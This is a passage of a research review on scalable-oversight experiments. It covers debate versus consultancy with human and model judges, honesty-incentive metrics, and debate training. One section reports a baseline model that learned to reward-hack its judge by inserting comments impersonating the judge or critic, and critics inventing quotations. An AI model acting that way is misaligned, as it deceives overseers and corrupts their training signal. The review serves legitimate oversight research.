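Debate scored ten points higher than consultancy (p < 0.01). Its advantage was 15 points among mainstream judges and five among sceptics, but a test of the difference between these advantages was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

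The sceptics started out almost as accurate as the other judges. A judge's general outlook was a poor predictor of their answer to a particular question, because a person can be right that masks work and still misjudge a claim about cloth masks. The experiment therefore shows that debate helped people from both camps, which is a weaker result than showing that it overcame a false view of the world.

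The comparison with consultancy is also weaker than it looks from the p-value, because Rahman and colleagues did not assign judges to protocols at random. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more careful. Comparing each protocol's final accuracy with its own starting point removes some of this bias and still leaves debate about eight points ahead. But careful people may also learn more from whatever they read, so some of the eight points could come from how the judges were selected. In the published version, Rahman and colleagues report an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points across claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

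Debate also made the judges' confidence ratings more accurate. Their average squared error, known as the Brier score, fell from 0.272 to 0.231 in debate and rose from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancy. As in New York, judges in consultancies would have done better by answering "50%" every time, which scores 0.25.

### Questions on which a mistaken belief leads to a mistaken answer

Carro and colleagues wrote their questions so that judges' general beliefs would affect their answers. For example, they first asked a judge whether anyone had ever developed aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. The judge then chose between two statements about the 1970s. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The other was that it paid for exploratory research and concluded such flights were not viable. Anyone who thinks supersonic aircraft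 never worked should prefer the second statement, which is false.

The researchers recruited about 690 people through Prolific, a site for paid studies, and kept 507. They excluded people who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast, and randomly dropped some responses where correct or mistaken general beliefs were too common. Participants promised not to look anything up. Most of those who judged alone fell into these three groups:

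| | Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Corrected p-value | Average hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 | £16.93 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 | £11.48 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 | £19.63 |

The p-values include a Holm correction, which raises them to allow for the number of tests. In the debate group, 19 judges went from wrong to right and four went from right to wrong. Without the correction, those numbers would give a p-value of about 0.003, so the improvement remained significant after a severe correction.

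Still, 57.6% is only 53 correct answers out of 92, and a group of people guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Better evidence comes from two other groups, who read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among 127 judges in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% among 105 in the other, though neither gain was significant after correction. Across all three groups, 157 of 324 judges (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right afterwards. Accuracy after the debate was clearly better than guessing, since the margin of error runs from about 53% to 64%. The combined results also suggest that the typical gain is nearer ten points than 16.

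Debate finished nine points ahead of consultancy, similar to the results with hidden stories, but a gap that size between groups of 92 and 80 could easily be due to chance. Pay also changed during the study, and debate judges averaged almost 50% more per hour than consultancy judges. This may only mean that debates took less time than expected, but if higher pay made judges more attentive, it favoured debate.

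The third group tested whether the benefit of a debate carries over to other questions. After reading about American policy in the 1970s, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Judges were right 58.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance even without the correction. Carro and colleagues take the similarity to the 57.6% on the debated questions as a sign that the benefit transfers. But their margin of error allows a difference of 13 to 15 points in either direction, so the benefit could also have largely disappeared.

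These judges did much worse than the 84% to 88% in debates about hidden stories, probably because they had nothing to check, whereas judges of hidden stories could at least rely on the quotations. In one published debate, an expert points out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the opponent replies that nobody had developed an aircraft that could reliably reach supersonic speeds for commercial use. A judge who has never heard of Concorde and isn't allowed to look it up has only one expert's word against the other's.

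Some of the errors may also come from the answer key. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists checked them. For example, they marked as true the statement that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, but whether it is true depends on what counts as an organ.

### Keeping a right answer and giving up a wrong one

A change in accuracy combines two different effects. Let $a$ be the share of judges who start with the right answer, $l$ the share of those judges who abandon it, and $c$ the share of the other judges who correct their mistake. Final accuracy is then

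$$a(1-l) + (1-a)\,c.$$

Both rates can be calculated from the published percentages. The debate figures below for Carro and colleagues combine all three groups who answered the debated question again.

| | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 15% | 45% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 31% | 46% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 16% | 35% |
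| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 44% | 41% |

Debate did not correct mistakes more often than consultancy in either experiment. Its only advantage was that judges who were already right were much less likely to be talked out of their belief.

This makes sense because half of all consultants tell the truth, and judges tend to believe consultants. In the COVID-19 experiment, consultants who argued for the truth persuaded 75% of the judges who had been wrong, while those who argued for a falsehood persuaded 51% of the judges who had been right. In a debate, one expert always defends what the judge already thinks. This makes mistaken judges harder to correct than they are with an honest consultant, but it also makes correct judges much harder to mislead.

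Judges who changed their minds without regard to the truth would abandon right and wrong answers equally often. Carro and colleagues' consultancy judges came close to this, abandoning right answers 44% of the time and wrong answers 41% of the time. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100. Judges in the main debate group became more accurate, but their average confidence rose less, from 58 to 68.

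The same debate protocol can therefore appear very helpful or harmful depending on which judges the experimenter recruits. At the rates in Carro and colleagues' debates, a group that starts at 20% accuracy would finish at about 45%, and one that starts at 50% would finish at 59%. A group that starts at 80% would fall to 74%, because it has many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to correct. Debate would lower accuracy for any group that starts above 69%, or above 75% at the rates in the COVID-19 debates. Real losses would probably be smaller, since people who know a subject well are harder to mislead.

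Carro and colleagues deliberately recruited about as many people with mistaken general beliefs as with correct ones. In the debate group, accuracy on the specific questions rose from 20% to 44% among those with mistaken beliefs and from 62% to 70% among the others. After the debate, most people who started with a mistaken general belief still gave the wrong answer. If the group had included one mistaken person for every ten correct ones, its accuracy would have started at about 58% and risen by about ten points instead of 16.

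Recruiting by general belief also left the groups unequal. People with mistaken beliefs started at 37.5% accuracy in the consultancy group and 20% in the debate group. This gap explains most of the ten-point difference in the groups' overall starting accuracy, and it gave the debate group more room to improve.

The strength of a belief matters as well as its direction. Carro and colleagues chose obscure topics on which people would have only weak opinions. In their COVID-19 experiment, Rahman and colleagues wanted strong opinions, and also recorded how sure judges were of each answer. After a debate, judges corrected 62% of the wrong answers they had given with confidence below 40, but only 33% of those given with confidence above 70. After consultancy, judges corrected 42% of these high-confidence errors, although the difference between the protocols was not statistically significant. Carro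 and colleagues' experiment therefore mainly tests whether debate can move people who are wrong but unsure, while the COVID-19 experiment tests whether it can help people with firm general views and moderate knowledge of the details.

To predict how a protocol would work for a particular group of overseers, an experimenter should measure both rates separately for confident and unconfident judges. The experimenter can then reweight the results to match the overseers' mix of beliefs.

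### Three judges instead of one

Combining several judges' answers might correct individual mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting 216 of their judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The groups were formed only for analysis, and the judges did not know their answers would be counted as votes. Majority voting was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, though the second increase amounts to only two groups. The improvement after the debate was significant under both methods (p = 0.028 after correction), and 65.3% was the highest accuracy of any procedure with human judges.

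Most of the benefit is simple arithmetic. If each judge is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

The 324 judges who read these debates were right 58.6% of the time. At that accuracy, the formula gives 62.8% for a majority vote, almost exactly the observed result. Voting lowers accuracy when judges are usually wrong. If each is right 44% of the time, the majority is right only 41% of the time. After the debate, groups in which most members had started with a correct general belief were right 83% of the time by majority vote, and groups in which most had started with a mistaken one were right 42% of the time. Larger panels would tend to improve the accuracy of groups that mostly started with a correct belief and reduce that of groups that mostly started with a mistaken one. Voting therefore helps only if the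 protocol has made the typical judge better than chance.

Discussing the debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In one condition, two to four judges talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, while a coordinator kept the conversation going. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 63.0% before and 62.2% after, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, each judge discussed the debate with two language models. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not significant.

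### Language models with a belief

Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges, all weaker than Claude Opus 4.5, which argued the cases. Without special instructions, the commercial models already answered most questions correctly, so there were few mistakes to correct. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, which was just significant, and made no clear difference to GPT-4o and two Gemini models. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate (p = 0.068) and from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy.

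The small open models had a more basic problem with argument order. Gemma-3-4b's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, largely because it tended to pick whichever argument came first. It was right 67.7% of the time when the true side came first and 27.3% when it came second.

To get models that started with mistaken beliefs, the researchers had to write the beliefs into the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 then moved further towards whatever it had been told to believe. Its score rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a correct belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a mistaken one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o did better, with average scores across the two kinds of belief rising from 50.3% to 60.1% and from 53.8% to 60.9% respectively. But the instructions told a model to answer authentically from the assigned perspective and not to rely on its general knowledge, while also telling it to change its mind if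 the debate gave it strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen these demands as conflicting. It is therefore hard to tell whether a model that kept a mistaken belief was unpersuaded, as a person would be, or was just following its instructions.

Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic profiles and COVID-19 opinions of their human judges. When the debaters also knew the profile, GPT-4o was right after 78.5% of debates, compared with 69.8% without a profile and 70.1% for the human judges. However, the profile did not make GPT-4o better at standing in for a person with those beliefs. It agreed with the corresponding human judge in 66% of debates with a profile and 68% without one.

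Panels of models gained little in Carro and colleagues' experiments. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than three, and making three copies reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion did help panels of seven that combined different models and personas, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Since these panels varied both models and personas, the experiment cannot show which kind of variety helped.

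### Judging a system that is usually right

Overseers may also get their beliefs from the system they are supposed to check. If a model has usually been right, trusting its next answer is reasonable, but that trust makes the remaining errors harder to notice. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) began *Confirmation bias* by re-examining the sandwiching experiment of Bowman and colleagues, in which people with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people without it. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many successful participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

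That strategy works even if the person never scrutinizes the model. Suppose a person knows 20% of the answers and the model is right on 75% of the others. Together they score 80%, five points more than the model would score alone if it were right on 75% of all the questions. If the model improves to 98%, the same strategy adds only 0.4 points. It helps because the person knows things the model does not, which will happen less often as models improve.

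Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects that few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, medicine, and Lojban, an invented language. In their first experiment, 192 people answered one question on each subject with the help of GPT-3.5, which answered three of the four correctly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. All 192 could then question the model freely.

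Participants improved from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time (p = 0.007). Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the benefit was not significant in the planned test. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, the arguments did seem to help when the model was wrong.

Participants received £18.16 and could earn another £6 if their way of questioning the model raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by at least ten points when GPT-3.5 imitated it on 72 other questions. The bonus did not depend on whether their own answers were right. Telling people about the bonus made no difference, and nobody earned it. By Smith's standard, this payment was hardly salient, since participants could not know what to ask the model to earn it.

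The second experiment gave people more time, better incentives and access to the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions for $17.50 apiece. They saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online without AI. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. People with the list scored 73% and people without it 74%, while accepting GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75%. The list may have been a poor guide, because specialists thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to help.

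Participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of the later participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias. A reader who finds a web page that supports one of the model's claims may take that as support for the whole answer.

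Another possible explanation is that the questions GPT-4 got wrong are ones on which the most easily found web pages are misleading, so that even an unbiased reader would become more confident in the wrong answer. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by having other people research the same questions without seeing the model's answer. If they also move towards the same wrong answers, the sources are at least part of the cause.

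Recchia and colleagues had ten people work without AI, and they averaged 73%, no worse than those who had seen GPT-4's answers. Their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with four among people who saw the answers but no list. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. Someone who always accepts GPT-4's answer gets exactly 75%, so widespread deference would explain why scores varied so little among people who saw the answers. Seeing the answer may have helped the weakest participants and held back the strongest, although ten people are too few to be sure.

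In the 2026 published version, Recchia and colleagues stress that their disappointing results apply only to the simple protocols they tested. Neither experiment included a debate in which opponents could answer each other. In a test of debate under the same conditions, judges would learn which answer the system had given and how often the system is right, and a second expert could then attack that answer.

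## What should an experiment compare, and what should it score?

An accuracy of 84% in debate is better than the 74% that judges in New York reached in consultancy, but worse than the 90% a judge could reach by simply believing an expert who is right that often. Experimenters must choose which comparison to make and decide whether judge accuracy is the right thing to measure.

### What each baseline tests

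Comparing debate with assigned consultancy shows how well an opponent protects the judge from an adviser who is as likely to lie as to tell the truth. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that this is an easy test, because it only measures whether hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had also said that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline.

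One remedy is double consultancy, which removed most of debate's lead over consultancy in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Averaged over all stages of the experts' training, the model judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% with double consultancy and 77% with debate. Merely averaging the judge's verdicts on two separate consultancies, one for each answer, raised accuracy to 72%, because it cancels out a general tendency to believe or disbelieve consultants.

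Comparing a protocol with direct answering, where the judge answers without the experts, tests whether the experts help at all. This test is easy to pass when the judge cannot read the text, and harder when the judge sees everything and might solve the problem alone. For tasks with a hidden text, Kenton and colleagues suggest a much more demanding comparison, with a judge who can read it. Debate failed to match that judge's performance. Carro and colleagues used each judge's first answer as the baseline instead of having a separate group answer directly. This accounts for what each judge already knew, but people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

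Open consultancy is closest to how people use AI systems now. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer of a deployed model is often a person deciding whether to accept its answer. But this baseline depends heavily on the honesty of today's models. Recchia and colleagues describe a stricter version, proposed by Roger in 2024, in which the expert chooses an answer and then trains on how convincing the judge finds it. They agree that this version would be harder to beat, but note that even the untrained one has been hard to beat reliably.

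An experimenter does not need new sessions for every baseline. Kenton and colleagues ran consultancies for both answers to each question and asked the expert model separately which answer it would give. They then got the results for open consultancy by keeping only the consultancies that matched the expert's choice. The baseline that takes the least work is to accept the expert's own answers without any argument.

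### When the expert is right 90% of the time

Deferring to an expert who is right 90% of the time scores 90% and takes the judge no effort. To see what a protocol has to achieve, let $p$ be the share of questions on which the expert is right. With $a_T$ and $a_F$ again standing for the rates at which the judge accepts true and false answers, judge accuracy is

$$p\,a_T + (1-p)(1-a_F).$$

In New York, judges accepted about 88% of true answers and 40% of false ones from human consultants. In debate, they were right 84% of the time. That figure does not depend on $p$, because the judges did not know which answer an expert would have chosen freely. If these rates held for experts of any reliability, the results would be as follows.

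| How often the expert is right | Deference | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 74% | 84% |
| 75% | 75% | 81% | 84% |
| 90% | 90% | 85% | 84% |
| 98% | 98% | 87% | 84% |

Debate is ten points ahead of consultancy in the first row and slightly behind it in the third, where both do worse than deference. The lower rows are rough estimates because the rates would not stay the same, since judges who knew most consultants were honest would trust them more. Kenton and colleagues also found that model judges did worse against false answers the expert had chosen than against assigned ones, probably because questions that mislead the expert are harder.

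At 90% accuracy, there are nine right answers for every wrong one, so rejecting 1% of the right answers cancels out catching 9% of the wrong ones. A judge who catches every error can reject at most 11% of the right answers before always deferring becomes more accurate. For a judge who catches half of the errors, the limit is just under 6%.

A judge who knows how reliable the expert is should take that into account. Suppose a debate that is right 84% of the time goes against the expert. The expert is still right with probability

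$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.16}{0.9 \times 0.16 + 0.1 \times 0.84} = 63\%,$$

so the judge should overrule the expert only after an unusually one-sided debate, one that would leave a neutral judge more than 90% sure. A judge who combined the two sources perfectly would never do worse, on average, than by deferring. People do not manage this reliably, since Recchia and colleagues told their participants that the model was mostly right and still saw them score slightly below it.

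Even a protocol that beats deference may not be worth running. If it raises accuracy from 90% to 92%, the overseer gains only two more correct answers for every 100 debates. That may be worth the effort for choosing a drug dose but not for choosing a film.

### How much more does an honest expert earn?

A more basic problem with accuracy is that a protocol can score well without giving the expert a reason to stay honest, which matters when developers want to use the protocol to train the expert. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately useless protocol called OpenTrust, in which the expert chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would score over 90% and beat many serious protocols with weak judges. But it would reward the expert equally for true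 and false answers.

They propose measuring the reward for honesty directly, with what they call the agent score difference:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_\top - \log p_\bot.$$

Here, $p_\top$ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an expert has argued for it, and $p_\bot$ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the same expert has argued for it. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to one. If a judge believes the expert with probability 0.8 when the expert is honest and 0.6 when the expert is lying, the difference between the natural logarithms is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are one, so the score is zero.

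In a debate between identical experts who write at the same time, the judge sees the same transcript whichever expert we consider, so the two probabilities add up to one and the agent score difference measures the judge's accuracy. With direct answering, the score depends only on what the judge already believed, because the expert earns most by agreeing with the judge. Direct answering is therefore a useful baseline even when the judge lacks information, since it shows how much incentive for honesty the judge's own knowledge provides.

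The New York figures illustrate this for an expert who receives a fixed prize for winning. The value of honesty is then the difference between honest and dishonest experts' win rates.

| | Honest expert wins | Dishonest expert wins | Value of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human consultancy | about 88% | 40% | 48 points |
| Human debate | 84% | 16% | 68 points |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 74% | 13% | 61 points |
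| GPT-4 debate | 78% | 22% | 56 points |

With a $10 prize, a human expert who switched from arguing for the false answer to arguing for the true one would gain $4.80 on average in consultancy and $6.80 in debate. The gain is larger in debate only because liars won less often there, 16% of the time compared with 40% in consultancy, where nobody could contradict them. Honest experts also won slightly less often in debate.

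Inferring the 88% requires assuming that honest and dishonest consultants were equally common. For GPT-4, Michael and colleagues report accuracies of 74% with honest consultants and 87% with dishonest ones. These average 80.5%, close to the reported 80%, which supports this method. The small gap between the two protocols for GPT-4 is not significant.

When the assignment is even and the prize is fixed, the value of honesty equals twice the accuracy minus 100 points. The two measures must then rank protocols in the same order, so the objection to accuracy does not overturn the New York result. Switching measures does not strengthen the result either, because debate's advantage doubles from ten points to 20 but so does the margin of error, giving a range from about zero to 42. The two measures can disagree in open consultancy, where accuracy depends on how often the expert chooses the truth.

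The scale also matters. If the judge's probabilities had equalled these winning rates, the logarithmic version would be 0.79 for consultancy and 1.66 for debate. Honesty would then be worth 2.1 times as much in debate, instead of 1.4 times. For their own experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a squared-error version, which avoids infinite scores. The formula they print simplifies to

$$2\,(p_\top - p_\bot),$$

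so it is the same difference in points on another scale.

They tested it on 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and stronger models, some with a calculator, were the experts. In the version they call "propaganda", the judge reads one statement arguing for one answer and cannot reply, much as a rater scores a single output in ordinary training.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | In points |
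|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37–1.42 | 68–71 |
| Direct answering | 1.24 | 62 |
| Propaganda | 1.23 | 61 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28–0.37 | 14–18 |

An experiment that compared debate only with consultancy would show an advantage of at least 50 points, but the advantage over direct answering is only six to ten points. Consultancy also did far worse than propaganda, even though the judge could ask the consultant questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues infer that the conversation made this judge easier to manipulate. But the consultants were also given different instructions, which said their sole goal was to convince the judge, so the conversation may not be the only cause.

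Honesty can be the better strategy on average even when lying is better on some questions. Suppose honest experts win 84% of debates. They might have an 84% chance of winning on every question, in which case honesty is always the better choice. Or they might always win on 84% of questions and always lose on the rest, in which case an expert who could recognise the losing questions would do best to lie on them. The average value of honesty is 68 points in both cases. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend also looking at the worst scores, because a single successful deception could be catastrophic.

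Finding the questions on which judges do worst requires several judges per question. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the pooled verdicts of up to six judges were right in 95% to 98% of debates, so most individual errors must have been spread across questions that other judges got right. This suggests that lying would have benefited a debater on only a few questions.

### When the judge's verdict is the final decision

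Some protocols are used to get answers rather than to train a model. A hospital that asks a model for a diagnosis, or a company that asks whether software is safe to install, wants the right answer to that question. It cares about the reward for honesty only insofar as the reward affects the answers it gets, so judge accuracy is a sensible measure in these cases.

The two uses can favour different judges. Suppose again that the expert is right 90% of the time. A strict judge accepts 60% of true answers and no false ones, and a lenient judge accepts 98% of true answers and 60% of false ones.

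| | Value of honesty | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 60 points | 64% |
| Lenient judge | 38 points | 92% |

The strict judge gives the expert a much stronger incentive to be honest, but it makes far more wrong decisions because it rejects so many good answers. The lenient judge is better for deciding the current questions, but an expert trained on its verdicts would earn a reward for most of its lies.

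Accuracy also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Rejecting safe software may cause a day's delay, while accepting software with a hidden flaw could do far more harm. The protocol in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reflects this difference by accepting an answer only if it passes checks that each have a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If experimenters report $a_T$ and $a_F$ separately, readers can work out accuracy, the value of honesty and the harm from errors for their own circumstances.

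### Training experts on the judge's verdicts

The agent score difference shows how a model would score when told to be honest or dishonest. It can't show what the model would learn to do after thousands of rewards, which training experiments test directly. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their measure relies on current models imitating both kinds of behaviour reasonably well.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small model by today's standards, to debate copies of itself about stories hidden from the judge. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers played out the rest of the debate after each one, then trained the model towards the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side, without using the correct answers. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained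 on human verdicts, stayed fixed while the debaters improved.

Debate training raised judge accuracy by four percentage points, whereas consultancy training only made the consultant more convincing. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had at the start. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this change was barely significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quotations repeated those in its first.

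The researchers then showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had not been used in the training. The debaters that had convinced the original judge also convinced GPT-4o (their win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, a sign that they had partly learned tricks that worked on the original judge. An experiment on people could include the same check by bringing in new judges after the experts have practiced at length with the old ones.

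This experiment also bears on how to pay experts. Debaters trained on the judge's confidence, which corresponds to the linear payment, won 59% of their debates against debaters trained on its logarithm. The logarithm gives both debaters an incentive to reach a stalemate, and removing it did not make them weaker.

The model in that experiment always defended an assigned answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the model find its own answers to competition mathematics problems. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), one model learns from another model's ratings. Reward hacking means exploiting the rater's mistakes to get better ratings without doing better work.

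Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, an expert called Alice solves a problem and the judge decides whether the answer is right. In debate, a second expert, Bob, criticises the solution first. Each time, the judge gives eight separate verdicts. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share. The same model learns both roles. They used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a third version, which trained Alice on them directly and showed roughly how much improvement was possible.

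| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Alice alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Debate, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, rewarded by the answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. More importantly, the baseline's accuracy fell after its peak while Alice's reward kept rising, whereas debate held its accuracy. Developers without an answer key cannot see that peak, so they would not know when to stop training the baseline.

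The baseline Alice had learned to cheat. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or Bob. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

To track this, Kenton and colleagues measured how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no connection with the truth. It is closely related to the value of honesty. If $p$ is the share of solutions that are right and $q$ is the share the judge accepts, the coefficient equals

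$$(a_T - a_F)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}.$$

It fell steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer in debate.

Rewards also had a stronger effect than instructions. In one version, Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws. Bob often conceded early in training, but by the end rarely did so and behaved just like a Bob told to attack. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, Alice still reached about the same peak accuracy as usual during training. They call this a mild test, since a model with bad habits from earlier training might be harder to correct than one with bad instructions.

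The success depended on limiting the length of Bob's criticism. In preliminary runs with no limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it may also have stopped Bob from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will usually lead players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

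Bob's dishonesty may be tolerable if developers discard Bob after training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, explain that they keep only Alice's first answer once the model is in use. They compare Bob to a motivated defence attorney, who argues as forcefully as possible whatever the truth. Developers who wanted people to base decisions on reading the debates would have to care what Bob said.

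Rebuttals made no difference with the normal judge but helped with a weaker one, which the researchers stopped from reasoning before its verdict and limited to fewer than 50 words. With the weaker judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply improved both the judge's verdicts and Alice's accuracy, though her replies also relied on capital letters and accusations. An experiment that finds no benefit from rebuttals may therefore have used a judge that did not need them, or critics that had not yet learned to make false claims.

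It is less clear how much the critic has to learn. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that did not train alongside Alice gave results no better than the baseline. They also cite an experiment in which Gould and colleagues imitated training by generating many answers and keeping the best. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic contributed little.

In another 2026 experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues also trained a model on mathematics with a weaker judge. The model's solutions became more accurate even as its critic learned to win with baseless objections. Carro and colleagues cite both training experiments as promising but consider exploitation of the judge an unsolved problem. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems Wells and colleagues used were too easy, since the model could already solve most of them and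 the researchers had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement.

A model can improve even while its judge gets worse. Suppose the critic is so intimidating that the judge accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If 80% of solutions are right, the judge's verdicts are correct just 35% of the time. Even so, a right solution is four times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one, so the reward still favors right answers. But the value of honesty is only 15 points, so training on such a weak signal would probably be slow.

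Experimenters can run a small version of this test with people. They would let experts choose which answer to defend, pay them whenever the judge accepts it, and record the share who choose the true answer in each round. If honesty earns more, that share should rise. If it levels off, the experimenters can check whether the remaining lies cluster on particular questions, which would mean the experts had learned where the judge is easy to fool.

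## Do results with human participants carry over to AI systems that outmatch them?

Smith's fifth condition, parallelism, is that laboratory findings hold elsewhere if the relevant conditions are similar. In oversight experiments, the judges meet this condition much better than the experts do, because the judges are human both in the laboratory and in actual oversight of AI systems.

Findings about judges therefore have the best chance of carrying over. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgement, contested values, limited attention, weak reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and difficulty verifying work that requires expertise. Ordinary participants have all of these limits. But the judge's situation in an experiment can differ from real oversight. Experimenters usually make half of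 the answers false so that they have enough lies to study. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a harder job, in which an auditor sees work that is nearly all fine and must stay alert for the rare exception.

An AI expert also writes faster than any person and knows more about most subjects. It can draft many arguments and choose among them. A human expert might try two or three drafts, while Khan and colleagues' debater chose from 16 and a developer could generate thousands. Training also optimises a model against its judge. The New York participants argued roughly 20 cases each, but a model in training may argue many thousands, and every verdict pushes it towards whatever won. The overseer does gain one advantage, because developers can copy a model or return it to an earlier state, which is impossible with a person.

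### How much of a model's persuasiveness is speed?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial language models with people who had good reason to try hard. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. They were not told whether the persuader was human. The table shows how far each group of people moved opinion relative to a chat on an unrelated topic, and how much further the models moved it.

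| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Online workers who had done best in a persuasion tournament | The tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | Chose the topics, with about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

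In every group except the random workers, the best persuader won £1,000 and the next three won smaller prizes. For each conversation, the debaters also earned £15 multiplied by their effect relative to the AI's, or about £8.50. By Smith's standard, the pay was only partly salient, because nobody told the debaters how persuasive they had been, so they couldn't learn which arguments earned the money.

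A second experiment gave 43 of the debaters this feedback and eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They became only one point more persuasive, which was not significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI match the debaters' message length and response time. The debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds, while the AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once. With both limits in place, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

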